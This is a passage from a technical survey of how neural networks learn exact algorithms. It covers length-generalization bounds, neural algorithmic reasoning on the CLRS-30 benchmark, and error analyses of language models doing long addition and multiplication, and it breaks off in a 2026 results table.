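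If two programs *P* and *Q* ever disagree, there is a shortest string on which they disagree. *f*(*c*) is the maximum length of that string over all such pairs in which both programs have size at most *c*.

Chen and colleagues study a learner that is given the correct answer for every string up to a given length and picks the simplest program that fits. For finite-state machines with *c* states, strings up to length 2*c* − 2 are enough for the learner to generalize to longer ones, so ten states need at most 18 symbols. For one-layer C-RASP programs, the required length grows at most with the square of a bound on the size of the program's constants. They also found a bound on the required length for a restricted set of two-layer programs. They acknowledge that the learner is usually too slow to run and does not model the dynamics of real training.

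Yang and colleagues showed in 2026 that no such bound can be computed for two-layer C-RASP programs in general. With such a bound, one could check whether two programs ever disagree by running both on every string up to the bound. But for any polynomial equation, they can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every equation. The earlier two-layer bound is consistent with this result because it excludes programs with constant terms, such as one that checks that brackets nest no more than four deep.

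If the transformer uses fixed-precision numbers both inside and outside attention, a bound does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model. For example, a small program can check whether a string contains at least a million *a*s and accept it only if it does. On any string shorter than a million characters, this program gives the same answer as one that rejects every string, so training examples below that length can't distinguish the two.

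These results also assume a learner that sees every short string and fits them all perfectly, which ordinary training can't do. But they describe the worst case over all programs of a given size, so they don't rule out learning addition from short examples, as the grid agents did.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) allows for a limited number of training examples. It assumes fixed precision, no position encodings and randomly generated strings. One of the learners it studies draws random weights until it finds a set that fits all the examples. This roughly models the tendency of real training to find solutions that occupy much of the space of possible weights.

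They find that longer examples can help a network learn far more than additional short ones. One task is to say whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. The answer is always no for strings of fewer than 15 letters, so a network can't learn the task from those strings alone, however many it sees. A random string takes about 50 letters on average to include all 15, so moderately long strings are much more informative. Experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern, although the theory's constants are too large to predict the length needed for a particular model.

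Training can fall short even on tasks that should be easy in theory. A one-layer C-RASP program can decide whether a string contains more *a*s than *b*s, and the ideal learner needs only short strings to find it. But in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), transformers tested on this kind of task at ten times the training length averaged between 83 and 91 percent over 20 runs. Raising the maximum training length from 11 to 51 did not steadily improve the results.

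### Seeds, schedules and stages of failure

Results can vary widely with the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. McLeish and colleagues report that, in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with index hints, changing only the seed changed accuracy from near perfect at 100 digits to 0 percent at 90. Hou and colleagues found less but still significant variation with Turing Programs. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) note in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* that the Neural GPU's results on 2,000-digit numbers also came from only a few seeds.

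Newer designs train more reliably. Wei's network converged with all ten seeds, and Ito and colleagues' network converged with nine or ten out of ten, depending on the task. The grid agents are still sensitive to the schedule for adjusting the size of each training update, and longer training doesn't always help.

How researchers report results therefore matters. McLeish and colleagues average three runs, Zhou and colleagues report the best of ten, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports each model's best of five. The best run shows that training can find a solution, which is the right evidence for a theory about what is possible. Someone who needs a working network also has to know how often training succeeds, and should test the chosen run on new long inputs, because a low training loss doesn't show that the run will work on them.

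Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, examined why these failures happen. Shintani trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers, which between them include all 200 possible columns. The models had therefore seen every rule they needed for three-digit addition, but they failed at it for a series of different reasons:

- The first problem was layout. A one-layer model got 92 percent of two-digit sums right, but less than 0.1 percent when the same sums had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. Adding sums in this format to the training data raised the score to 44 percent.
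- The next problem was the hundreds digit. In two-digit sums, it is always 0 or 1 and only shows whether there was a carry, and the models continued to use it that way. Examples aimed at this error reduced it, while the same amount of ordinary extra data did not.
- Models that got the leading digits right often attached the wrong final digits. Training on examples that paired the two correctly raised accuracy to between 54 and 70 percent, compared with 31 to 42 percent for a control.
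- The remaining errors were mostly in the tens digit. In a larger two-layer model, further targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 percent.

Simplified versions of Abacus embeddings and position coupling did not solve the layout problem. This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because the methods were simplified and the models were extremely small. It does show that a model can learn every individual step without learning how to combine them, and that a single accuracy figure can hide several faults.

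### Who supplies the algorithm?

Nearly all of these successes depend on a designer who already knew the algorithm. Abacus embeddings line up the columns, which is the first step in long addition. Wei's grid reduces multiplication to an operation on neighbouring cells. Papazov and colleagues objected in 2025 that Turing Programs show the model every change of the machine's state, and that the model therefore only has to memorise an algorithm it has been given.

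Their own grid agents get less help, because they see the demonstrator's actions but not what it holds in memory, such as a carry. Each network therefore has to develop its own way of storing that information. But it is still learning a demonstrated procedure that someone else designed, rather than discovering how to add.

Training data that shows every step of every short problem can also fit a wrong rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state procedure that matches the correct 11-state one at every step on all binary sums of up to three digits, but stops too early on longer ones. Some of the networks they trained were large enough to learn either procedure, yet they reached the 5,000-digit test limit in five of six configurations. The data could not have ruled out the wrong procedure, so something about the network or its training favoured a general one. Why this happens, and how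 far it can be relied on, is still unknown.

The hardest case is learning from questions and answers alone, with no steps shown. E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function this way. His theorem doesn't rule out learning a particular function such as addition. The Neural GPU came close to doing so, but failed on some highly regular numbers of only a few digits. So far, the evidence supports the claim that training can find exact rules for individual steps, and sometimes the state needed to connect them, when a designer has decided how to divide up the work. It doesn't show that a network can reliably divide up the work itself.

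## Networks built in the shape of an algorithm

A designer who has to divide up the work anyway can build the division into the network's wiring. Research on neural algorithmic reasoning takes this approach, training networks to imitate the steps of classical algorithms such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Most of these networks are graph neural networks, which keep a list of numbers for each node (point) of a graph and update it using information from linked nodes.

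### Why imitate an algorithm that already works

A sorting program already sorts perfectly, so a network that imitates one needs some other purpose. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021), the essay that set out this research program, starts from the limitations of both algorithms and networks. An algorithm comes with a guarantee, but only for inputs in a fixed abstract form, while a network accepts almost any data without guaranteeing anything about the result.

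Dijkstra's algorithm finds the fastest route through a city if every road has a single known travel time. Real traffic data are noisy and incomplete, so someone has to reduce them to one number per road. The algorithm treats that number as exact, so if the estimates are bad, it can run correctly and still return a route that isn't the fastest. Veličković and Blundell call this the algorithmic bottleneck.

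Their workaround is to first train a network to imitate the algorithm on made-up abstract inputs, for which correct answers are easy to generate. The developer then freezes the part of the network that carries out the steps and trains new input and output layers to connect it to real data. Each road is represented by a long list of numbers instead of a single number, and training can use errors in the final route to correct the layers that produced the list.

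Attempts to teach networks algorithms began earlier. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014 joined a network to a memory that it could learn to read and write. The Neural GPU, whose trouble with long carries is discussed above, followed in 2015. The neural programmer-interpreter, from the same year, learned when to call existing smaller programs, so it is closer to today's tool use than to imitating an algorithm's steps. In 2019, Veličković and other researchers applied step-by-step imitation to graph networks.

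### Encoder, processor and decoder

The standard design has three parts. An encoder turns the problem and the algorithm's current state into a list of numbers *z*ᵥ for each node *v*. A processor, usually a graph network, carries out one step. A decoder reads the new state from the result, and the cycle repeats. The processor's update is called message passing:

*z*ᵥ ← *U*(*z*ᵥ, AGG *M*(*z*ᵤ, *z*ᵥ, *e*ᵤᵥ))

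*M* is a small learned network that computes a message from node *u* to node *v*, and *e*ᵤᵥ describes the link between them. AGG combines the messages from all nodes linked to *v*, for example by adding them or taking the smallest. *U*, also learned, computes the new numbers for *v*. The network uses the same *M* and *U* for every node at every step, so it can run on a graph of any size.

Hints are intermediate states of the real algorithm that serve as training targets. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, give the example of depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path as far as it goes before backing up. Its hints record whether each node is unvisited, in progress or finished, and when the search entered and left it. The training loss is the error on the final answer plus the error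 on these hints at every step. During training, the developer can supply the true state at each step, but in use the network continues from its own predictions, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

### One shortest-path update

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest path from a starting node to every other node. Each node stores the best distance found so far, *d*, and in every round compares it with the routes through its neighbours:

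*d*ᵥ ← min(*d*ᵥ, min over *u* of (*d*ᵤ + *w*ᵤᵥ))

Here *w*ᵤᵥ is the length of the link from *u* to *v*. Take four nodes, S, A, B and C, with one-way links S→A of length 5, S→B of 2, B→A of 1, A→C of 3 and B→C of 7. Starting from S, the distances develop like this:

| After round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

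In round 3, C receives 3 + 3 = 6 from A and 2 + 7 = 9 from B, and replaces its current 8 with 6, the smallest of the three.

A graph network already contains most of this procedure. The links determine which node sends to which, the designer can set AGG to take the minimum, and the processor runs in a loop. The network mainly has to learn to compute the message *d*ᵤ + *w*ᵤᵥ, a simple sum. A plain network that received the whole graph as one long list would have to learn the entire loop.

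Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this fit between network and procedure algorithmic alignment, and propose a way to measure it. Suppose a network has *n* learned modules and would execute the algorithm if each module computed a certain function. If the hardest of those functions takes *c* examples to learn, the measure is *n* × *c*, and a smaller value means better alignment. They proved that about *n* × *c* examples are enough for the whole network, under simplifying assumptions that include training the modules one after another with correct intermediate answers. In one of their examples, adding up the squared differences between all pairs of *k* objects, the bound for a plain network is larger than the bound for a graph network by a factor that grows as *k*².

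This explains why graph networks need fewer examples, but "learning" in the theorem means a small error on most random inputs of limited size, so the theorem doesn't guarantee exact execution. There is a stronger result for Bellman–Ford. *MINAR* (2026) cites a proof that a graph network that takes the minimum over messages from neighboring nodes must implement the algorithm if it trains successfully on a few well-chosen graphs.

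### The CLRS-30 benchmark

Early studies each used their own tasks and data. Veličković, Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, introduced a common test of 30 algorithms, named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. They began with 94 candidates from the book and left out problems whose correct answers take too long to compute for large inputs. They also left out tasks with numerical answers, since scores would depend on how a network represents numbers. The benchmark therefore doesn't include long addition, and its shortest-path tasks require the route, not its length.

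Every input becomes a graph. In sorting, each item is a node, and the answer is a pointer from each item to the one that comes before it in sorted order. Networks train on inputs of at most 16 items, and the standard test uses inputs of 64.

Scores usually measure the share of an answer's parts that are correct, such as the share of nodes with the right pointer. If a network got 97 percent of pointers right and its errors were independent, it would get every pointer right on only about one in seven 64-node graphs. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the share of fully correct graphs higher, but a benchmark average in the high nineties still falls short of exact execution.

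The table compares three networks: one that Ibarz and colleagues built in 2022, the best version by Huang and colleagues, and FloydNet, which Yu, Zeng and Ye introduced in *FloydNet* (2026). Greedy algorithms take the option that looks best at each step, and dynamic programming builds an answer from stored solutions to smaller problems.

| Type (number of algorithms) | Ibarz and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | FloydNet |
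|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | 75.6% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Searching (3) | 58.8% | 61.2% | 91.6% |
| Divide and conquer (1) | 76.4% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| Greedy (2) | 91.2% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 82.0% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Graphs (12) | 86.4% | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Strings (2) | 49.1% | 74.7% | 99.7% |
| Geometry (3) | 94.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| All 30 | 80.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% |

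Huang and colleagues improved the encoder by also training it to reconstruct the current state, sometimes with part of that state hidden. FloydNet changes what the network stores, keeping a list of numbers for every ordered pair of nodes. It updates the list for (*i*, *k*) by combining the lists for (*i*, *j*) and (*j*, *k*) across every intermediate node *j*. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds shortest paths between all pairs in much the same way, but FloydNet learns how to combine the two parts. Computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so a graph with twice as many nodes takes about eight times as much.

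Part of FloydNet's lead comes from data. It averages 90.1 percent with the benchmark's fixed training set and reaches 96.6 percent only with an unlimited supply of fresh examples. The extra examples raised its score on one string-matching algorithm from 27 to 99 percent.

Hints were less useful than the benchmark's designers expected. They raised FloydNet's score on depth-first search from 75 to 100 percent but cut its score on binary search from 94 to 25. These differences may not be due to hints alone, because predicting hints takes so much memory that the hinted networks had 8 layers and the others at least 32. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) used no hints and averaged 97.0 percent with a separate network for each task and 97.2 percent with one network for all thirty. FloydNet without hints averaged 94.8 percent.

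FloydNet's lowest scores are on quickselect, which finds the item of a given rank without sorting the whole list (80 percent), optimal binary search trees (83), the maximum subarray problem (86) and strongly connected components (90), which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another along one-way links. Mohsenvand traced several such failures to their causes:

- On strongly connected components, most wrong answers involved groups that other groups link to at several points. Small training graphs rarely contain these. Adding graphs designed to include them raised the score from 90 to 98 percent.
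- For optimal search trees, a search through a small set of candidate programs found the right rule from 200 training inputs, while ordinary training didn't. Mohsenvand wrote the set knowing the answer, so this shows only that the network's operations can express the rule.
- Depth-first search has no known shortcut that would let a network do many steps at once, so the number of rounds has to grow with the graph. A network limited to eight rounds got 73 percent.

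### What goes wrong on larger inputs

The standard test uses inputs only four times the size of those in training. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) extends it to graphs with few links per node, which need little enough computation to be processed at 1,600 nodes. In a similar test at 160 nodes, FloydNet got nearly every node right on breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm but only 61 percent on depth-first search.

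Larger problems often produce larger numbers, and *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) reports that networks trained on Bellman–Ford can't handle values outside their training range. In *KNARsack* (2025), Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues met the same difficulty with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The standard algorithm fills a table with the best value for each number of items and each limit, then works back through the table to find which items to take. They trained one network for each phase, on problems with at most 16 items and a limit of 16.

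In larger problems, the table contained larger values than any in training. A processor designed to ignore the overall scale of the values raised the share of exactly correct solutions from 18 to 51 percent at 32 items and a limit of 32. At 64 items and a limit of 64, none of the versions solved any test problem exactly, although they had solved about 90 percent at the training size. The second network tended to learn a shortcut when its input included the items' values, so Požgaj and colleagues gave it only the table and the weights.

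A second source of error is the continuous state that most processors carry from step to step. Small inaccuracies in it add up because nothing removes them. Mohsenvand measured this on depth-first search by subtracting the network's score for the best wrong pointer from its score for the correct one, so a negative margin means the network chooses wrongly. The margin was about 15 at depths seen in training and fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 further down the search tree.

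In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) showed that a network can reproduce every hint without having learned the step of breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a starting node by one link per step. They trained 23 copies of a network, differing only in the random seed, on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes. Six copies matched every hint at every step of all 6,000 graphs, yet failed on large graphs that were both deep and densely linked. After a number of perfect steps, these copies suddenly marked nodes as reached long before the search could have reached them. On a 1,024-node graph, one copy was exact for 15 steps and had marked every node as reached by step 17.

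The number of links at each node, an input the algorithm doesn't need, caused the failure. In dense graphs, this number was at the top of its training range, where it gradually pushed the network's internal state towards "reached". Raising the input made the network fail sooner. Holding it at a typical value removed the failure from all six copies, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. Resetting the internal state every four steps fixed five of the six.

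All 23 copies handled mazes up to 403 steps deep, so they would have passed a test of depth alone. Large random graphs would also have been a poor test of this failure, since an 800-node graph in the benchmark is typically only about four steps deep. Some of the benchmark's own models, which don't receive the number of links, failed differently. They marked everything as reached at a fixed step, on both sparse and dense graphs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend checking the range of every input and testing on graphs that are deep as well as large. They studied only one algorithm and don't claim that others fail in the same way.

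More varied training can help networks handle larger inputs. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) used the fact that an algorithm often takes the same next step on many inputs. For example, in insertion sort, extra items at the end of the list don't affect what happens at the beginning. They trained networks to predict the same step for all such inputs, which raised accuracy on larger inputs up to threefold.

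### Forcing the state to be discrete

A more direct remedy is to allow only a few states and return the network to one of them after every step, which removes small errors before they build up. Gleb Rodionov and Liudmila Prokhorenkova did this in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024). Each node has a state from a short list, attention selects one source instead of blending several, and a separate mechanism handles numbers such as distances. Their networks made no errors on larger inputs for several graph algorithms. Because the set of transitions is finite, anyone can check them one by one.

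The method depends heavily on hints, which define the allowed states and supply the correct state at every training step. According to Mohsenvand, the version without hints labels only 79 percent of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) applied the idea to sorting in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it left past every larger one. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 swaps places with the 6 and then the 4, and stops at the 2.

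On lists of 16 items, the benchmark's standard network quickly reduced its error on the final answer during training, but its error on the hints hardly moved. The output decoder, applied to the network's internal state after every step, already gave a fully sorted list by step 4 for 32 of 64 inputs, whereas insertion sort itself never finished before step 14. The network had learned a shortcut to the answer and largely did not follow the procedure it was supposed to imitate. The training curves cover only 1,000 updates, compared with the usual 10,000, so longer training might have improved the hints. But the result shows that a high score on CLRS-30 is weak evidence that a network follows the named algorithm.

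Mylonas and Spyropoulos's own network arranges the items in a chain and gives each item one of six states, such as "being inserted" or "next to be compared". After training only on lists of 16 items, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128. It also needed an extra node, linked to all the others, to indicate when an item had reached its place. When they removed only the training signal for whether an item had reached its place, keeping the discrete states and their supervision, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16.

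Mohsenvand built a network that has discrete states without training on hints. It counts how many intermediate nodes pass learned tests, and keeps only whether one count is larger than or equal to another. It rebuilds its state from these yes-or-no results in every round, so no continuous value can drift. On a map of 250 towns up to 63 roads from the start, three trained copies each found every town's predecessor, although no training graph was more than 15 roads deep. Three copies with a continuous state got 58, 27 and 137 right. On the benchmark, the discrete version was right on every test input for 9 of the 12 algorithms whose answers depend only on comparing numbers.

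### How much the designer supplies

The most exact networks also receive the most help. For insertion sort, Mylonas and Spyropoulos supplied the chain, the six states, the correct state at every training step, the signal for the end of each insertion and the result of every comparison between neighbouring items. The network learned only how to respond to those comparisons. In Mohsenvand's discrete networks, a fixed rule adds up the lengths of routes, and some settings differ from task to task. Choosing the better type of network for each algorithm gave an average of 98.0 percent, but some of those choices were made after seeing results. With the choices originally planned, the average was 94.8 percent.

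Many systems also rely on outside information about when to stop. The standard SALSA-CLRS models run for exactly as many steps as the real algorithm takes on each test input, and so did Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's. In ordinary use, nobody would know that number without running the algorithm. Mohsenvand's discrete networks don't need it on most tasks because they stop when their state no longer changes.

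The founders might not object to any of this, because they wanted to apply known algorithms to messy data and care more about whether the trained processor is useful there. Their main early example is XLVIN, a reinforcement learning system that imitates a planning algorithm called value iteration. It learned from less data than more traditional methods and compared well with a system that applied the algorithm directly to estimated numbers. These results support the argument about the bottleneck, but they only measure performance on the task. Nothing in the two-stage design ensures that a frozen processor still executes its algorithm once a new encoder feeds it real data, and the failures on unfamiliar values suggest that it often might not.

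FloydNet's results outside the benchmark are good but mixed. It beat the other networks in its comparison at predicting contacts within molecules and at one of two image tasks, but trailed the best of them on two tasks involving peptides. Yu and colleagues trained it separately for these tasks, so only its design carried over, not a learned algorithm. FloydNet was also tested on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With ten attempts per case, it found an optimal tour in 99.8 percent of cases with 100 to 200 cities and arbitrary distances. A standard heuristic did so in 38.8 percent. This is the kind of improvement Veličković and Blundell hoped for on hard problems, but the network can't prove that a particular tour is optimal.

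Researchers have also adapted the benchmark for language models. *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) presents the benchmark's tasks as word problems. ChatGPT solved them by writing and running Python, so the algorithm ran outside the network. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the recorded steps into text for training and testing.

Mohsenvand attached a small discrete network to a frozen language model with 7 billion weights. The language model reads sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the small network links them to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. After training on texts of at most 16 statements, six copies answered every question correctly on texts of 1,000 statements. The language model alone scored 44 percent on texts of that length.

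The same approach raised the language model's score from 33 to 65 percent on CLUTRR, a set of family stories written by crowd workers. Only frontier reasoning models did as well or better, and the best of them scored 73 percent. When Mohsenvand supplied the family relations directly as a graph, the network answered correctly on every story with five to ten relations. Most of the remaining errors therefore come from turning the text into relations, the step that Veličković and Blundell wanted learned encoders to improve.

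## Testing addition and multiplication digit by digit

Researchers built most of the networks described so far for a single algorithm and knew exactly what was in the training data. Companies train general-purpose language models on enormous amounts of text that they rarely publish, so outside testers can't know which arithmetic problems a model has seen or which number lengths are new to it. Testers can still measure accuracy at each length and study the mistakes.

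### Designing the test

Random numbers are the safest choice, because a model may have seen a well-known sum before. The tester should draw them separately for each length, because nine out of ten numbers below a million have six digits, and drawing evenly from that range would mostly test six-digit numbers.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, shows that a model's score depends heavily on the range of numbers tested. Two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion weights, both get every product of numbers up to 20 right. On products of numbers up to 99, the smaller one scores 93.2 percent and the larger one 98.6 percent. Sato instead proposes testing every case in order of size until the first mistake. GPT-5.2, told to answer with only the integer, got every product up to 126 × 126 right, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. This method is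 practical only for small problems, and each result holds for only one prompt. With five wordings of the question, the limit before the first mistake varied from 26 to 43 for a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

The tester should turn off calculators and code execution, or the score may reflect an outside program. The token limit matters too, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives the first digit of its answer. A score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the limit and how many replies ran out of tokens.

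Only an exact match should count as correct. A 100-digit answer with one wrong digit has 99 percent of its digits right but is still the wrong number. The tester also needs a fixed rule for finding the answer in a reply. Bie and colleagues remove the commas and take whichever string of digits is closest to the correct sum, so a reply that contains both a right and a wrong answer passes. Mohsenvand accepts only the last number the model puts in a box.

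### Google's test of addition

In *AI-rithmetic*, published in February 2026, Bie and colleagues tested models with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemma 3 27B (an open model), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without the ability to run code. Other prompts they tried did not give significantly better results.

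Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. But models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones. If the only problem were a small chance of error in each column, longer sums should always be harder.

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model seems to have added the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. In a close-carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that sums to 9, or fails to carry from a column that sums to 10. These sums include any carry from the column to the right.

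Take 52,814,671 + 31,267,545. The third column from the left sums to 10, so it is a close carry:

```
column sum       8   4  10   8  12  12  11   6
first number     5   2   8   1   4   6   7   1
second number    3   1   2   6   7   5   4   5
correct answer   8   4   0   8   2   2   1   6
carry dropped    8   3   0   8   2   2   1   6
```

If the model drops that carry, its answer is 83,082,216, with one wrong digit. If it shifts the second number one place to the right, almost every digit changes:

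```
first number     5   2   8   1   4   6   7   1
second number        3   1   2   6   7   5   4   5
wrong answer     5   5   9   4   1   4   2   5   5
```

Bie and colleagues turned these patterns into rules so they could sort thousands of wrong answers automatically. They label an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match those of the sum you get by shifting one number by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002 percent of the time. They label an error as a close carry if the first wrong digit from the left is one too low and the column to its right sums to 10, or if the digit is one too high and that column sums to 9. They also count "runaway" answers, which are at least 50 percent longer than the correct sum and sometimes have thousands of digits.

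| Model | Errors that are misalignments or close carries | Digits per token | Usual size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly came from misaligning the numbers. These labels describe what the wrong answers look like, but they don't prove that the models were lining up columns. They also leave more than a third of GPT-5's errors unexplained.

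Close-carry errors look largely random. To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. If a model fails at each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *i* successes before the first failure is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. They set *p* for each model from its overall error rate on these sums. The predictions were often close to the results, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

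Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that these errors occur because the model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity, and noise sometimes pushes the estimate over the threshold. A noisy procedure would produce random slips of this kind. However, Bie and colleagues found only that errors at different positions within a sum are independent, which doesn't show whether a model would fail at the same place if it tried the same sum again.

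### How tokens get in the way

Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model's software divides numbers into tokens. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which group digits in threes from the left. In their example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the tokens are:

```
without commas:   830 208 0    +  352 945 6    =  118 315 36
with commas:      8, 302, 080  +  3, 529, 456  =  11, 831, 536
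```

Without commas, the first token of a seven-digit number covers the millions to the ten-thousands, but if the sum has eight digits, its first token starts at the ten-millions. Commas make the tokenizer group digits from the right, so the tokens line up by place value. On 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

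Singh and Strouse checked that the grouping was responsible. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas, while extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help. Without separators, GPT-3.5 did worst when the answer was longer than both numbers being added, getting only 8.25 percent of those sums right. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. Singh and Strouse argue that such a rigid pattern suggests the model was following a systematic but flawed procedure rather than loosely matching similar sums. The number of carries had no clear effect on accuracy, although carries make sums harder for people.

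Newer models still have this problem to some extent. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. This explains some of the unevenness in its results. A test that used only 30, 60 and 90 digits would therefore overestimate GPT-5's accuracy. Giving each digit its own token doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models that do this made more misalignment errors overall.

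### Multiplication since 2023

Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the schoolbook method means computing *n*² single-digit products and then adding up the rows. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made multiplication a standard example of what language models could not do. ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 59 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger numbers.

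The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, covering nearly every pair of numbers up to a certain size. It multiplied new pairs of numbers of those sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they added worked steps to the training examples, and when they trained for far longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without steps.

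Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to calculations they have already seen rather than apply a general rule. Their evidence is that the partial calculations needed for correctly answered products appeared much more often in the training data than those needed for wrongly answered ones. They also looked at products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a combination missing from the training data. Of the correct answers, 82.3 percent had at least one mistake in the written steps, so the model can't have got those answers just by following its own working.

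Their second argument, a theoretical one, is that transformers might be inherently limited because errors compound from step to step, as in the formula *p*ⁿ. But the size of the error rate doesn't follow from this argument, and a model with a much lower rate can handle much larger problems before it fails.

Language models have become better at multiplying large numbers, but progress has been uneven. According to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of seven fixed products, no model could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789 in May 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got it right five times out of five. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reported in April 2026 that every model it tested failed with 15-digit numbers.

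### Digits, words, images and audio

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested whether models get multiplication wrong because they misread the numbers. It presented the same 10,000 problems as digits, number words, images and, where a model allowed it, speech. When asked only to identify the numbers, the models were right more than 99 percent of the time in every format, so most of their failures came from the calculation.

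To measure difficulty, they multiply the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36, this "arithmetic load" is 4 × 4 = 16. Zeros count for less because they need little work. For two numbers without zeros, the load is 36 if each has three digits, 64 if each has four and 100 if each has five. They then fitted a curve for each model and format:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × load))

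For GPT-5.4 reading digits, *a* is 11.08 and *b* is −0.161. The curve gives about 99 percent at a load of 36, 68 percent at 64 and less than 1 percent at 100, where each number has two more digits than at 64.

The format usually mattered less than the load. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell to 50 percent at a load between 52.6 and 54.0 in all five formats. Some models had more trouble with images of number words. Grok 4.20's accuracy fell to 50 percent at a load of 51 for these images, compared with 70 for typed digits.

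Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. It made no mistakes in any format up to a load of 100, so Balter and colleagues gave it harder problems. It began to make mistakes only at a load of around 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took more than an hour per format, while the others took minutes.

### Results in autumn 2026

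The comparison in *Sketchpad* gives the clearest picture of recent models. Mohsenvand ran it mainly to test a system he designed that works on a digital sheet. It has 20 addition problems at each of five lengths from 10 to 1,000 digits, and 20 multiplication problems at each of six lengths from 2 to 20 digits. The models had no tools, and nearly all used a high reasoning setting or their highest. For each problem, a model had one attempt and could write up to 32,768 tokens, including its reasoning.

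| Model | Sums, 10–100 digits (of 60) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products (of 120) | Total (of 220) | Failures that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 | 0 of 4 |
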